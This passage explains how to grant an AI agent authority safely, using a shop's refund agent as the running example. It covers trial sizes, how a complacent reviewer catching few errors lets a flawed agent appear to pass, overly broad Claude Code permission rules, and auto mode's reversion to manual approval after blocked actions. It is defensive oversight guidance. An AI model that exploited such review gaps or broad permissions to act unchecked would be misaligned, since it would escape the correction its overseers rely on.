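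The manager should also decide in advance how many cases to count. If she just waits for 84 correct refunds in a row, an agent that is right only 95% of the time will get them after about 1,470 cases on average, which her shop handles in less than a week. In a single trial of 84 cases, the same agent has about a 1% chance of making no errors.

That 1% holds only if someone notices every error. If the clerk catches only 22.5% of them, as in the earlier example of skimming, the agent has a 39% chance of appearing to pass. Complacent reviews can therefore give the agent more authority because its errors go unnoticed. Having a second clerk work the trial cases independently would prevent this, and would take little work for only 84 cases.

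A step can also be much larger than it looks. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Some of these rules allowed any Python program. Since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, the agent could do almost anything. Auto mode now ignores such broad rules.

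It must also be possible to reduce an agent's authority. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The shop could return refunds to draft mode after a set number of errors, and whenever the vendor changes the model. Without a rule fixed in advance, the manager has to decide just after a mistake, when a foolish but cheap error may worry her more than a plausible and expensive one.

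This method doesn't suit some permissions, because a single error would do too much harm. The shop would need nearly three years of error-free refunds to show that the agent exposes customer records in fewer than one in 100,000 cases, so the manager would do better never to give it access to the full customer file.
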